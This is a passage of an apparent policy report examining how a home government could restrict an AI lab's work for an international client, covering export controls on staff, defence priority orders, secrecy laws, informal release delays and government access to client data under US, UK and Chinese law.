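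A government can also avoid the problem by exempting the lab's own staff. Commerce eventually did this for Anthropic, but the company's foreign employees waited 14 days for permission to use Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. That would be a long time for a reduced team to handle a dangerous fault alone, especially if a copy of the model were still running at the client's seat. Nothing in the EAR prevents Commerce from including the exemption in its first letter.

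Rozenshtein also expects such controls to make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. This would affect an international project more than most employers, because its member governments will want their own scientists to take part. A scientist who could suddenly lose access has a good reason to work elsewhere.

### Americans at work abroad

None of these rules stops the 70 from working at the seat. The government's main power under the EAR to restrict what people do is in eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. Anyone who is not a foreign person counts as a US person. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains that the term also covers companies incorporated in the US and their foreign branches. The rule therefore applies to the lab as well as to the 70.

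US persons need a licence to support certain work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist such work. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* notes that BIS expanded these restrictions in March 2021 to cover support for military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia.

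In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to computer chips. It told all US persons that helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, and that they now needed a licence to do so. They needed one even to service machines that were not subject to the EAR. American equipment makers pulled staff out of Chinese plants, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

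BIS has since narrowed the chip rule. By August 2026 it no longer applied to individual Americans working for companies with headquarters in the US or a listed partner country, unless the employer was majority-owned by a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. This rule therefore no longer prevents an American at ASML from servicing such a machine. An American working for a Chinese chipmaker still needs a licence, which BIS refuses by default for most such work.

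BIS could try to use the same rule to call the 70 home from Europe, since it can send individual notices to US persons whose work "could involve" the forbidden kinds of support. But the legal basis would be weak for a civilian project run by US allies. Most of the prohibitions apply only to certain countries, and the exception is the one on chemical and biological weapons. BIS would have to argue that developing a general AI model might support such weapons, perhaps because the model could help someone design a pathogen.

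That argument is strained, though BIS made a comparable one when it linked chip factories to weapons of mass destruction. BIS would have a stronger case if China or Russia belonged to the organization, because it could then point to military intelligence. An order on this basis would apply to the Americans themselves, so they could not escape it by resigning from the lab and joining the client's staff.

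### Researchers in Japan and China

Since May 2022, Japan's deemed-export rule has depended more on a person's ties than on their passport. Before then, a Japanese company could generally share controlled technology without a licence with any resident of Japan, and a foreigner became a resident by taking a job there or staying six months. The company now also needs a licence to share it with residents, including Japanese citizens, who are under strong foreign influence. These are people who have an employment contract with a foreign government or company, get at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, or act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions. A Japanese lab that lent its researchers to an international client might have to check whether their new contracts created such a tie.

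China requires leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026). Similar limits have long applied to senior officials and to state executives with access to confidential information.

China's new border rules, which have a clearer legal basis, took effect on 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the authorities can now stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator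 said the rules were aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. A Taiwanese official quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) objected that the rules gave officers more discretion and legalized practices that had previously lacked a legal basis.

Later that month, Beijing extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). They now needed permission for even short trips abroad. The report did not describe a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the same terms applied to every restricted person's family. Beijing reportedly planned to add more people over time.

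A Chinese lab could therefore sign a contract to send 100 people to a project based in Europe and then find that its best researchers could not leave China. They might join meetings by video, but China's export law also covers controlled technology that a Chinese citizen provides to a foreign organization, so the government could restrict what they said in those meetings.

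## Can the home government order the lab to act, to stop or to keep silent?

Export controls govern where a lab's technology goes and who may see it. A home government also has powers over what the lab does at home. It can put its own orders ahead of a client's, impose secrecy, refuse to buy from the lab, or overrule its managers. All these powers have legal limits, but in 2026 the US government got American labs to change how they shared new models simply by asking.

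### Orders that jump the queue

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the US president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. He can do so when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Service says he must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot get it otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. However, the statute requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an order to a single lab might not require them.

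A company must normally accept such an order, known as a rated order, if it already supplies what is being ordered, and it must reschedule other work if it cannot do both. If the Pentagon placed a rated order that took up most of the lab's American computers for four months, the client's training run would have to wait, whatever the contract promised. The DPA also protects a company from damages for breaking another contract to comply, so the client would probably lose a lawsuit in an American court. Arbitrators in Geneva might not recognize that protection.

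The lab could reject an order for a service it does not offer, but it is unclear whether a version of its model without the usual safeguards would count as one. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon was also threatening to label the company a security risk, and that it made no sense to call the same model both dangerous and essential. The Pentagon chose to apply the security label rather than use the DPA.

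The DPA does not allow the government to seize a lab. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let the original power to requisition property expire in 1953. Most of the remaining powers are temporary, and they lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap spending law, would move their expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The president signed the stopgap law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

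A lapse in the Defense Production Act would help the client only a little. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's guide to the 2025 lapse, explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse but can arguably place new orders under some existing ones. The Act's protection from damages never expires. A lab that already has a rated contract with the Pentagon could therefore still have to put the Pentagon's orders ahead of the client's.

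A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Because presidents declare national emergencies themselves, this limit may not restrain them much. The administration has recently used the Defense Production Act mostly to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) includes a gas pipeline and power lines among its examples from October.

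### Secrecy

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office withholds a patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency believes that publishing the application would harm national security. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it. While the order is in force, the inventor needs permission to describe the invention to anyone who did not already know about it, which could include the client. An inventor in the US also needs a licence to apply for a patent abroad within six months of applying at home.

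A lab can mostly avoid this law by not applying for patents, and AI companies already keep many of their training methods as trade secrets. A client that insists on patents for its member states would give the government a chance to intervene.

Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. That normally excludes work that the lab does for the client with the client's money. But officials could classify a training method that the lab developed under a Pentagon contract, and the lab would then need permission to use it in the client's model. A lab with both customers would need to keep the two sets of work separate, which is difficult when the same engineers build the same underlying model for both.

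Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret no matter who produces it. In 1979 the government used that law to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research but think Congress would have to pass a new law. Courts would presume that a ban on publishing research violates the constitutional right to free speech. To defend the ban, the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher expect this right to cover the algorithms behind a model but probably not the weights. The right would also help the client less than it would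 help a scientist who wants to publish, because a lab that secretly hands its work to one client is not obviously speaking to the public.

### Exclusion from government business

The government can also hurt a lab by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Agencies normally use this power against suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on their systems.

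The Pentagon made the designation under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that the designation under one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. According to HSF Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

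The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any lab that updates its own models. A lab that took instructions from a foreign client would be even easier to describe as a risk, even if the client were an organization of American allies.

A designation does not bar the lab from working for the client, and a lab that has lost its government contracts may be more eager to keep its other customers. But the penalty could spread to the lab's suppliers. When the Pentagon announced its decision in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The company replied that the law covers only the contractors' work for the Pentagon. If Hegseth were right, a cloud company with military contracts could not host the client's project for a designated lab.

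### Control over the company or its deals

In September 2025, the Dutch government took partial control of Nexperia, which makes simple computer chips, mostly for cars. Nexperia has its headquarters in the Netherlands but belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company. The economy minister feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. The minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to bar the company for up to a year from moving assets, replacing managers or making other major changes without his approval. A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an administrator's control.

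China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finish most of its chips, and carmakers on several continents soon warned of shortages. The minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025, but the court's measures remained in place.

A similar order could override the lab's work for an international client. It could stop the lab from moving equipment, staff or know-how to the project's seat, even if that were in a friendly country. Buying the lab would not give the client much protection, since Wingtech owned all of Nexperia and still lost control of it. But the Dutch law concerns the supply of goods in an emergency, and using it against an AI lab would raise new legal questions.

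Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which the government used to stop the University of Manchester's licence in 2022, also lets ministers block or reverse deals for control of a company. That same year they ordered Nexperia to sell most of a chip factory it had already bought in Wales. The Act could cover a plan like Forethought's, in which the client owns the finished model, but would be much harder to apply if the client only paid for answers from a model the lab kept.

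China has gone further by intervening in the sale of a company that had moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April China's state planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. If a client asked a Chinese lab to reincorporate in the host state, the lab might still be subject to Chinese control, particularly if its founders or researchers still had ties to China.

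The US president has no general power to take over a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. A 1948 law does let the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces, but the government would have to interpret it broadly to cover a lab's general-purpose models. If the client bought a stake in the lab, the president might also be able to block the investment as a threat to national security.

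The penalties and the routes to a court vary widely.

| Power | Consequence of disobeying | Review open to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| US priority order | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, if deliberate | Request to the Commerce Department for an exception, then federal court |
| US invention secrecy order | Up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and loss of the patent | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and a claim for compensation |
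| US supply-chain designation | No order to disobey; the loss is government business | Federal court |
| Dutch order over Nexperia | Minister can block or reverse the company's decisions | Dutch administrative courts |
| UK order on a deal | Up to five years in prison, and fines of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Judicial review |
| Chinese security review of foreign investment | Forced sale of the shares or assets | None, because the decision is final |

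The lab can usually challenge an order against it in court, except under China's investment review. The client's position is weaker, because the order is not addressed to it.

### Requests that carry no legal order

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new AI models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the intended process, in which the National Security Agency tests a model's hacking abilities against a secret standard. If the model is powerful enough, the developer gives the government access 30 days before any release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not define a trusted partner or specify when the developer may release the model to everyone else. It invokes no statute and disclaims any power to require a licence.

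The export directive that made Anthropic switch off two models came ten days after the order. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. According to an Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. An international client outside the partner group would have waited about 12 days, even though no one had ordered the delay.

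### The British testers

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading labs have since voluntarily let it test many of their models before release. Anthropic gave the institute an early version of Mythos in April 2026 but did not give it early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Similar American organizations had received the model.

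Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of US organizations, and that the company was working with the US government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. Outsiders could not yet tell whether this was a lasting change. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so Mythos 5.1 might have been an isolated case.

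On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

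The White House wanted US systems secured before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the government had made the request "because they're American companies" and that it followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The institute's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra fits that policy if US agencies had tested the model first.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, citing the company's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. This evidence is circumstantial, because Anthropic made that decision more than three weeks before the request became public and declined to comment on the reason. But its announcement shows that it was discussing foreign access with the US government at the time.

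On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that American developers could again give the institute models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, called the change a softer stance on international work on AI safety. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. The reversal came too late for the institute to test the September models before their release.

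Britain is one of the closest US allies, and its prime minister had met Trump at the United Nations two days before the Politico report. An organization of 20 states, some with weaker ties to Washington, could not count on a reversal within weeks.

### Why a lab complies

A lab may hold defence contracts from its home government, be waiting for export licences and be fighting the same government in court, all at once. Officials who are unhappy about one matter can make trouble in another, and they don't need to threaten this openly. When the Politico report appeared in September 2026, Anthropic was awaiting the appeals court's decision on its supply-chain designation, which came the next day. It had also seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could shut down its models.

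The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says that OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified Pentagon systems the day after the government punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate its own contract. It argues that the June export directive is now an implicit threat behind every later request, which makes the system voluntary "in name only". The think tank is inferring motive, though Altman's message shows that OpenAI would have preferred a general release.

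Companies can also have their own reasons to cooperate. Just Security argues that a leading lab gains from helping to decide who counts as a trusted partner, because a small circle of approved companies keeps out smaller competitors. On this view, the government and the lab may both benefit from an arrangement that keeps a foreign client waiting.

The British case was easy for the companies because the institute had no contractual right to the models. A client that pays for most of a lab's work could withhold payment or claim damages, so the lab would have more reason to resist its home government. How much more depends on what the lab could lose at home. A lab that earns $500 million a year from the client and $2 billion from the US government and its contractors would probably still do what Washington asked.

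### Why the client has little to challenge

American courts can usually review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences. A request has no legal consequences, at least on paper, because the lab may refuse it. The client would also have to show that the government, rather than the lab's own judgment, caused its loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over officials' pressure on social media companies to remove posts, because the plaintiffs could not adequately link the companies' decisions to that pressure.

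Courts can act when the coercion is well documented. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue its claim that a New York official had threatened insurers to make them stop doing business with the group. But that claim rested on free-speech rights, and the Court has held that foreign organizations acting abroad have no such rights under the US Constitution. The lab would be better placed to sue, but it is unlikely to do so if it has just complied to avoid a dispute with the government.

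The client could sue the lab for breach of contract instead. The client's case is stronger in one respect if the government made a request rather than a formal order, because the lab cannot say that the law forced it to break its promise. Even so, an American court might excuse the lab. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline had won about $25 million over the late delivery of its jets. The manufacturer argued that officials had informally asked it to put military work for the Vietnam War first. A federal appeals court overturned the award and held that such requests could excuse the delay, partly because the DPA would have allowed the government to insist. A lab asked to withhold a model would find this argument harder to make, because it is much less clear that any law would let the government insist on that.

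### The case for reviewing first

The government has a serious argument for seeing new models before anyone else. A model that finds software flaws can find them in American banks, hospitals and power grids, whose operators need time to repair them. Each additional organization that receives the model early increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it. US agencies also have secret intelligence about attacks other countries are planning, which labs and international clients probably lack.

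Informal requests also have practical advantages. The government can make one within hours, limit it to a single model and withdraw it without changing the law. A request is also milder than the June export directive, which cut off every foreign user and many of Anthropic's staff. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of rules or judicial oversight.

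Security is a weaker reason to keep models from the British institute than from a client that wants to use them widely, because wide use would give more people access. The institute's job is to find dangerous abilities before criminals do, and a second team of testers may notice something that the first one missed.

Even a short review would put the client at a lasting disadvantage if it applied to every version. If the lab finishes a new version every three months and the US keeps each one to itself for 30 days, the client is a version behind for about a third of the year. The other member states would be paying for a model that the US always gets first.

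## Can the home government obtain the client's data from the lab?

A home government may only want to know what the client is doing, without stopping the project. The lab will hold a lot of information about this, including training data from the member states, test results and the questions officials have asked the model. A US lab must generally hand over such material in response to a lawful demand, even if the servers are in Europe, and it may have to keep the demand secret. Treaties usually protect an international organization's data wherever it is stored, but UN bodies that use commercial cloud companies have doubted whether that protection works in practice.

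### Data on foreign servers

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the US but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The trial court held the company in contempt. On appeal, *Microsoft v. U.S.*, a 2016 opinion by Judge Carney, overturned both the contempt order and the demand for the Dublin emails. The court held that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not apply outside the United States, and it thought the invasion of the customer's privacy would happen in Ireland.

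The US government took the case to the Supreme Court. It argued that anyone who receives a subpoena in the US must produce material they control, even if they chose to store it abroad, and that email companies had long treated warrants the same way.

Congress ended the dispute with the CLOUD Act of March 2018, before the Court could rule. The US Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2024) now requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the country. The US Department of Justice maintains that the act only restored the law as it stood before Microsoft's victory and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data.

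This rule depends on whether the lab controls the data. In the invented example, the lab clearly controls whatever is on its American servers. If its engineers in California can also log in to the client's servers in Europe and copy files, it probably controls those files too. Some US courts test for control by asking whether a company has a legal right to a document, while others ask whether it could get the document in practice. Under the second test, the lab might have control because it can tell its 100 employees at the seat to fetch a file.

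The client could reduce this risk by giving administrator access only to its own 50 staff. The lab's people would then have to ask for every file they needed, which would slow their work.

### A narrow right to object

US Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018) gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand. The court may agree only if it finds that the disclosure would break the law of a "qualifying foreign government", that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that the interests of justice favour doing so.

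A foreign government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the US that lets each side's investigators seek data directly from the other side's companies, and its own law gives those companies a similar right to object. Britain signed the first such agreement in 2019, and Australia signed another in 2021.

The invented client is not American, but it would have trouble meeting the first condition, because an international organization is not a government and breaking its confidentiality rules does not count. Unless the host state has an agreement and its own law forbids the disclosure, the lab has to rely on comity, the older practice under which US judges may give weight to other countries' interests.

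The client may never hear about the demand. A judge can forbid the provider from telling anyone about it if notice might endanger a person, lead someone to destroy evidence or seriously jeopardize an investigation. The law sets no maximum length for such an order, though Justice Department policy since 2017 has generally limited prosecutors to requesting orders of one year or less.

The CLOUD Act makes one exception to these gag orders, which allows a provider to tell a qualifying foreign government about a demand that concerns one of that country's nationals or residents. An organization with its seat in Britain might count as a British resident. The lab could then tell the British government about the demand, but not the client.

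### Is a contractor lab a "provider"?

The Stored Communications Act covers services that let users send or receive messages, and services that store or process data for "the public". It probably covers a chatbot that a lab sells to millions of people. A system that the lab runs for one client is harder to classify, because a single organization is not obviously "the public". The Act could still cover the parts that the project's staff use to message one another.

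If the Act did not apply, the client might be worse off. Prosecutors could use an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which also reaches documents the lab controls abroad. The US Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for the contents of recently stored messages, so prosecutors must show a judge probable cause. A grand jury subpoena needs no such finding. The lab could ask a court to throw out an unreasonable subpoena, but it couldn't use the CLOUD Act's procedure for objecting.

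If a lab rents its computers from another company, the government can send a demand to that company too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google clearly offer storage to the public, and all three are American. A client that hired a French lab to avoid American law would still be exposed to it if the lab kept the project's files with one of them.

### Intelligence collection under section 702

Criminal investigators need a case, but intelligence agencies can use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compel US companies to help. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then choose the targets themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). *The restoration of FISA Section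 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

The agencies cannot target the lab, because the law protects American companies as well as citizens. But they collect both sides of a target's correspondence. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, acknowledges in a fact sheet that they capture a US company's information when a target talks to or about the company.

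An international organization can be a target. FISA's definition of a "person" includes groups and entities, and it does not exempt organizations that the US has joined. In 2014 the Washington Post reported that a certification the court approved in 2010 allowed the National Security Agency to gather intelligence about the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the International Atomic Energy Agency, all of which have the US as a member.

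In the invented example, the agencies could select the email addresses of the client's non-American staff in Europe and make the lab hand over what those people had sent through its systems, possibly including their questions to the model. The agencies collect data using identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, so the government would probably need another legal tool to get the model's weights, unless someone had sent them in a message or kept them in a target's account.

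In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that must help by changing the definition of an electronic communication service provider (JURIST, *Controversy and Change*, 2024). The definition now includes any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the programme, told Congress that the new definition covers "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

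In 2024 the Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for a narrow type of company, whose identity remained classified. A lab that manages servers for an international client easily fits the wording, so it would be relying on that promise.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. Congress had extended the original deadline of 20 April by 10 days and then by another 45, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The special court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders to companies remain in force until they run out. The court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. The transition rules are clearest about orders that companies had already received, so a lab that got its first order after June would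 have more grounds to challenge it.

The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In early December 2026 Congress was still considering whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups want any new version to require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans' messages, but that rule would not protect the client's foreign staff.

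If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An international client could still meet that test, since FISA's definition of a foreign power includes entities that foreign governments direct and control.

### British and Chinese law

Britain can order a company to keep the data on its systems readable. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires the company to be able to supply data when it receives a warrant. The notice alone does not oblige the company to hand over any data. The best-known notice went to Apple and concerned Advanced Data Protection, which stores encryption keys on customers' devices so that Apple cannot read their cloud files. Apple withdrew the feature from British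 users in February 2025.

The British government refused for almost two years to say whether it had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears claims about secret surveillance, confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the notice existed. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

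Apple, an American company, had the US government's help. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported a second British order, issued that September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes this order as limited to UK users. A British lab's home government would be the one making the demand, so the lab could not turn to it for help, although its client's member states could try to intervene.

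Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges who confirmed the notice, quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress say that Britain let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff but forbade it to discuss the details with Congress. A British lab under a similar notice would need the home secretary's permission to tell its client about it.

China imposes broader duties. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The 2021 Data Security Law also requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations.

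Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 goes, partly because another article tells the intelligence services to respect people's lawful rights. In 2019 the founder of the telecoms company Huawei said he would refuse a request to spy on customers. A client would have little reason to rely on a similar assurance from a Chinese lab, because the client would have no independent court to turn to if the lab complied with such a request.

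### Does the client's immunity follow its data?

International organizations have legal protection against these demands that ordinary customers lack. Section 3 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN's property and assets, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference by governments, courts or legislatures. Section 4 makes the UN's archives and all documents "belonging to it or held by it" inviolable, wherever they are. InterPARES Trust (2017), a research project on digital records, found comparable guarantees in the treaties of most international organizations.

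On this wording, the client's training data would stay protected on the lab's computers in California, because the client's ownership can be enough under section 4. The client's custody can also be enough, so a document that belongs to the lab is protected while the client holds it at the seat. Once the lab holds a document, it is protected only if the client owns it.

The 1946 convention covers only the UN, so a new project would need similar wording in its own treaty, and the lab's home state would have to join that treaty. A 1945 US law also gives some protection to organizations that the US belongs to and the president has designated. Their archives are inviolable, and their property is immune from search and confiscation whoever holds it. But unlike the UN convention, the law doesn't mention "any other form of interference", so the government could argue that ordering a lab to produce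 a file is not a search of the client's property.

Courts may also decide that an organization has given up its claim to a document by sharing it. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that papers the International Tin Council, a commodity organization, had properly given to outsiders, including its own member states, were no longer part of its protected archives. To avoid this precedent, the client would have to show that the lab merely stored the data on its behalf.

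Twelve UN organizations told the UN's Joint Inspection Unit that cloud services raised difficulties over immunity. In its report, *Managing cloud computing services in the United Nations system* (2019), the unit argued that digital data are assets under the conventions, so data that UN bodies store with private companies "should be subject to these immunities". It thought that immunity might override conflicting national laws, especially in countries that had ratified the conventions.

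The UN Secretariat was more cautious. Its cloud supplier had promised only to make a good-faith effort to tell anyone demanding UN data that it was immune. The Secretariat acknowledged that "United Nations data could be seized pursuant to subpoenas" and that it could not eliminate the risk. Its lawyers advised sorting data by sensitivity, and the Secretariat concluded that highly sensitive data should stay on systems it managed itself.

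In their formal reply, published by the United Nations (2020), the organizations said that nobody had broadly tested how immunity applies to cloud data. They also found it hard to negotiate with some large suppliers over how to assert immunity. A client that pays for most of a lab's work would have more bargaining power than a UN agency buying ordinary office software, and it could demand a contract that requires the lab to notify it of data requests and contest them. A gag order would still override the duty to notify, and if the lab then didn't tell the judge whose data was at issue, the judge might never consider immunity.

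The inspectors also recommended that contracts specify where the servers would be. The UN Development Programme, for instance, had asked for its Microsoft service to run from Ireland so that EU privacy law would apply. Specifying the location may help protect data from the government of a country where copies would otherwise be stored, but since 2018 it has given little protection when the American government demands data from an American company.

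### Which data belong to the client?

A lab produces much of a project's information itself, so the claim to immunity depends partly on the contract's ownership terms. If the contract has none, the likely position is as follows.

| Material | Likely owner | What it would give the home government |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from the client | Client | Member states' confidential records |
| Training data gathered by the lab | Lab | The lab's sources and methods |
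| Evaluation results | Client for delivered reports, lab for working files | The model's weaknesses and dangerous abilities |
| Logs | Lab | Who used the model, when and for what |
| Weights | Lab for its earlier models, uncertain for versions trained for the client | The model itself |

A client might overlook the lab's logs of how the model is used. If 20 governments use the model to prepare for trade talks, their questions reveal their negotiating positions. A lab normally keeps such logs for billing and for finding faults, and a contract that gives the client the finished model, as Forethought's plan does, could leave the logs with the lab. The client could claim the logs too, or have the lab delete them after a few days.

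When the lab starts from a model it already sells, the client might own the changes it paid for, but nobody can separate them neatly from the rest of the weights. A US agency that wanted to examine the new model could ask the lab for the earlier version, which the client does not own, and learn a good deal about the new one.

### The SWIFT subpoenas

The fullest example of a government obtaining an international service's data involves SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries the messages banks send one another to transfer money. In 2001 SWIFT kept copies of these messages for 124 days at two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia.

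To trace terrorists' money, the US Treasury began to subpoena the data in Virginia soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. SWIFT could not pick out individual suspects' messages, so it handed over large batches. Under limits that SWIFT negotiated, the Treasury could search the data only for links to terrorism, and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them. SWIFT told the central banks that supervised it, but the thousands of banks that used the service did not know.

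The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006, after the Treasury had issued dozens of subpoenas. That September the Belgian privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian and European data protection law by secretly transferring large amounts of personal data for years. The commission recognized that the company faced conflicting American and European duties. It closed the case in December 2008 and largely cleared SWIFT, which had by then changed some of its practices.

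SWIFT also built a data centre in Switzerland. From the start of 2010, SWIFT stored messages between European banks only there and in the Netherlands, so the copy in Virginia no longer included them. The United States now needed Europe's cooperation to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, but approved a revised one in July, which took effect on 1 August.

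Under the 2010 agreement, the EU's police agency, Europol, must check that each American request is necessary and as narrow as possible before SWIFT supplies the data. An EU official in Washington also monitors the searches. The checks were weak at first. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the written requests were too vague to assess properly and that Europol had approved them anyway.

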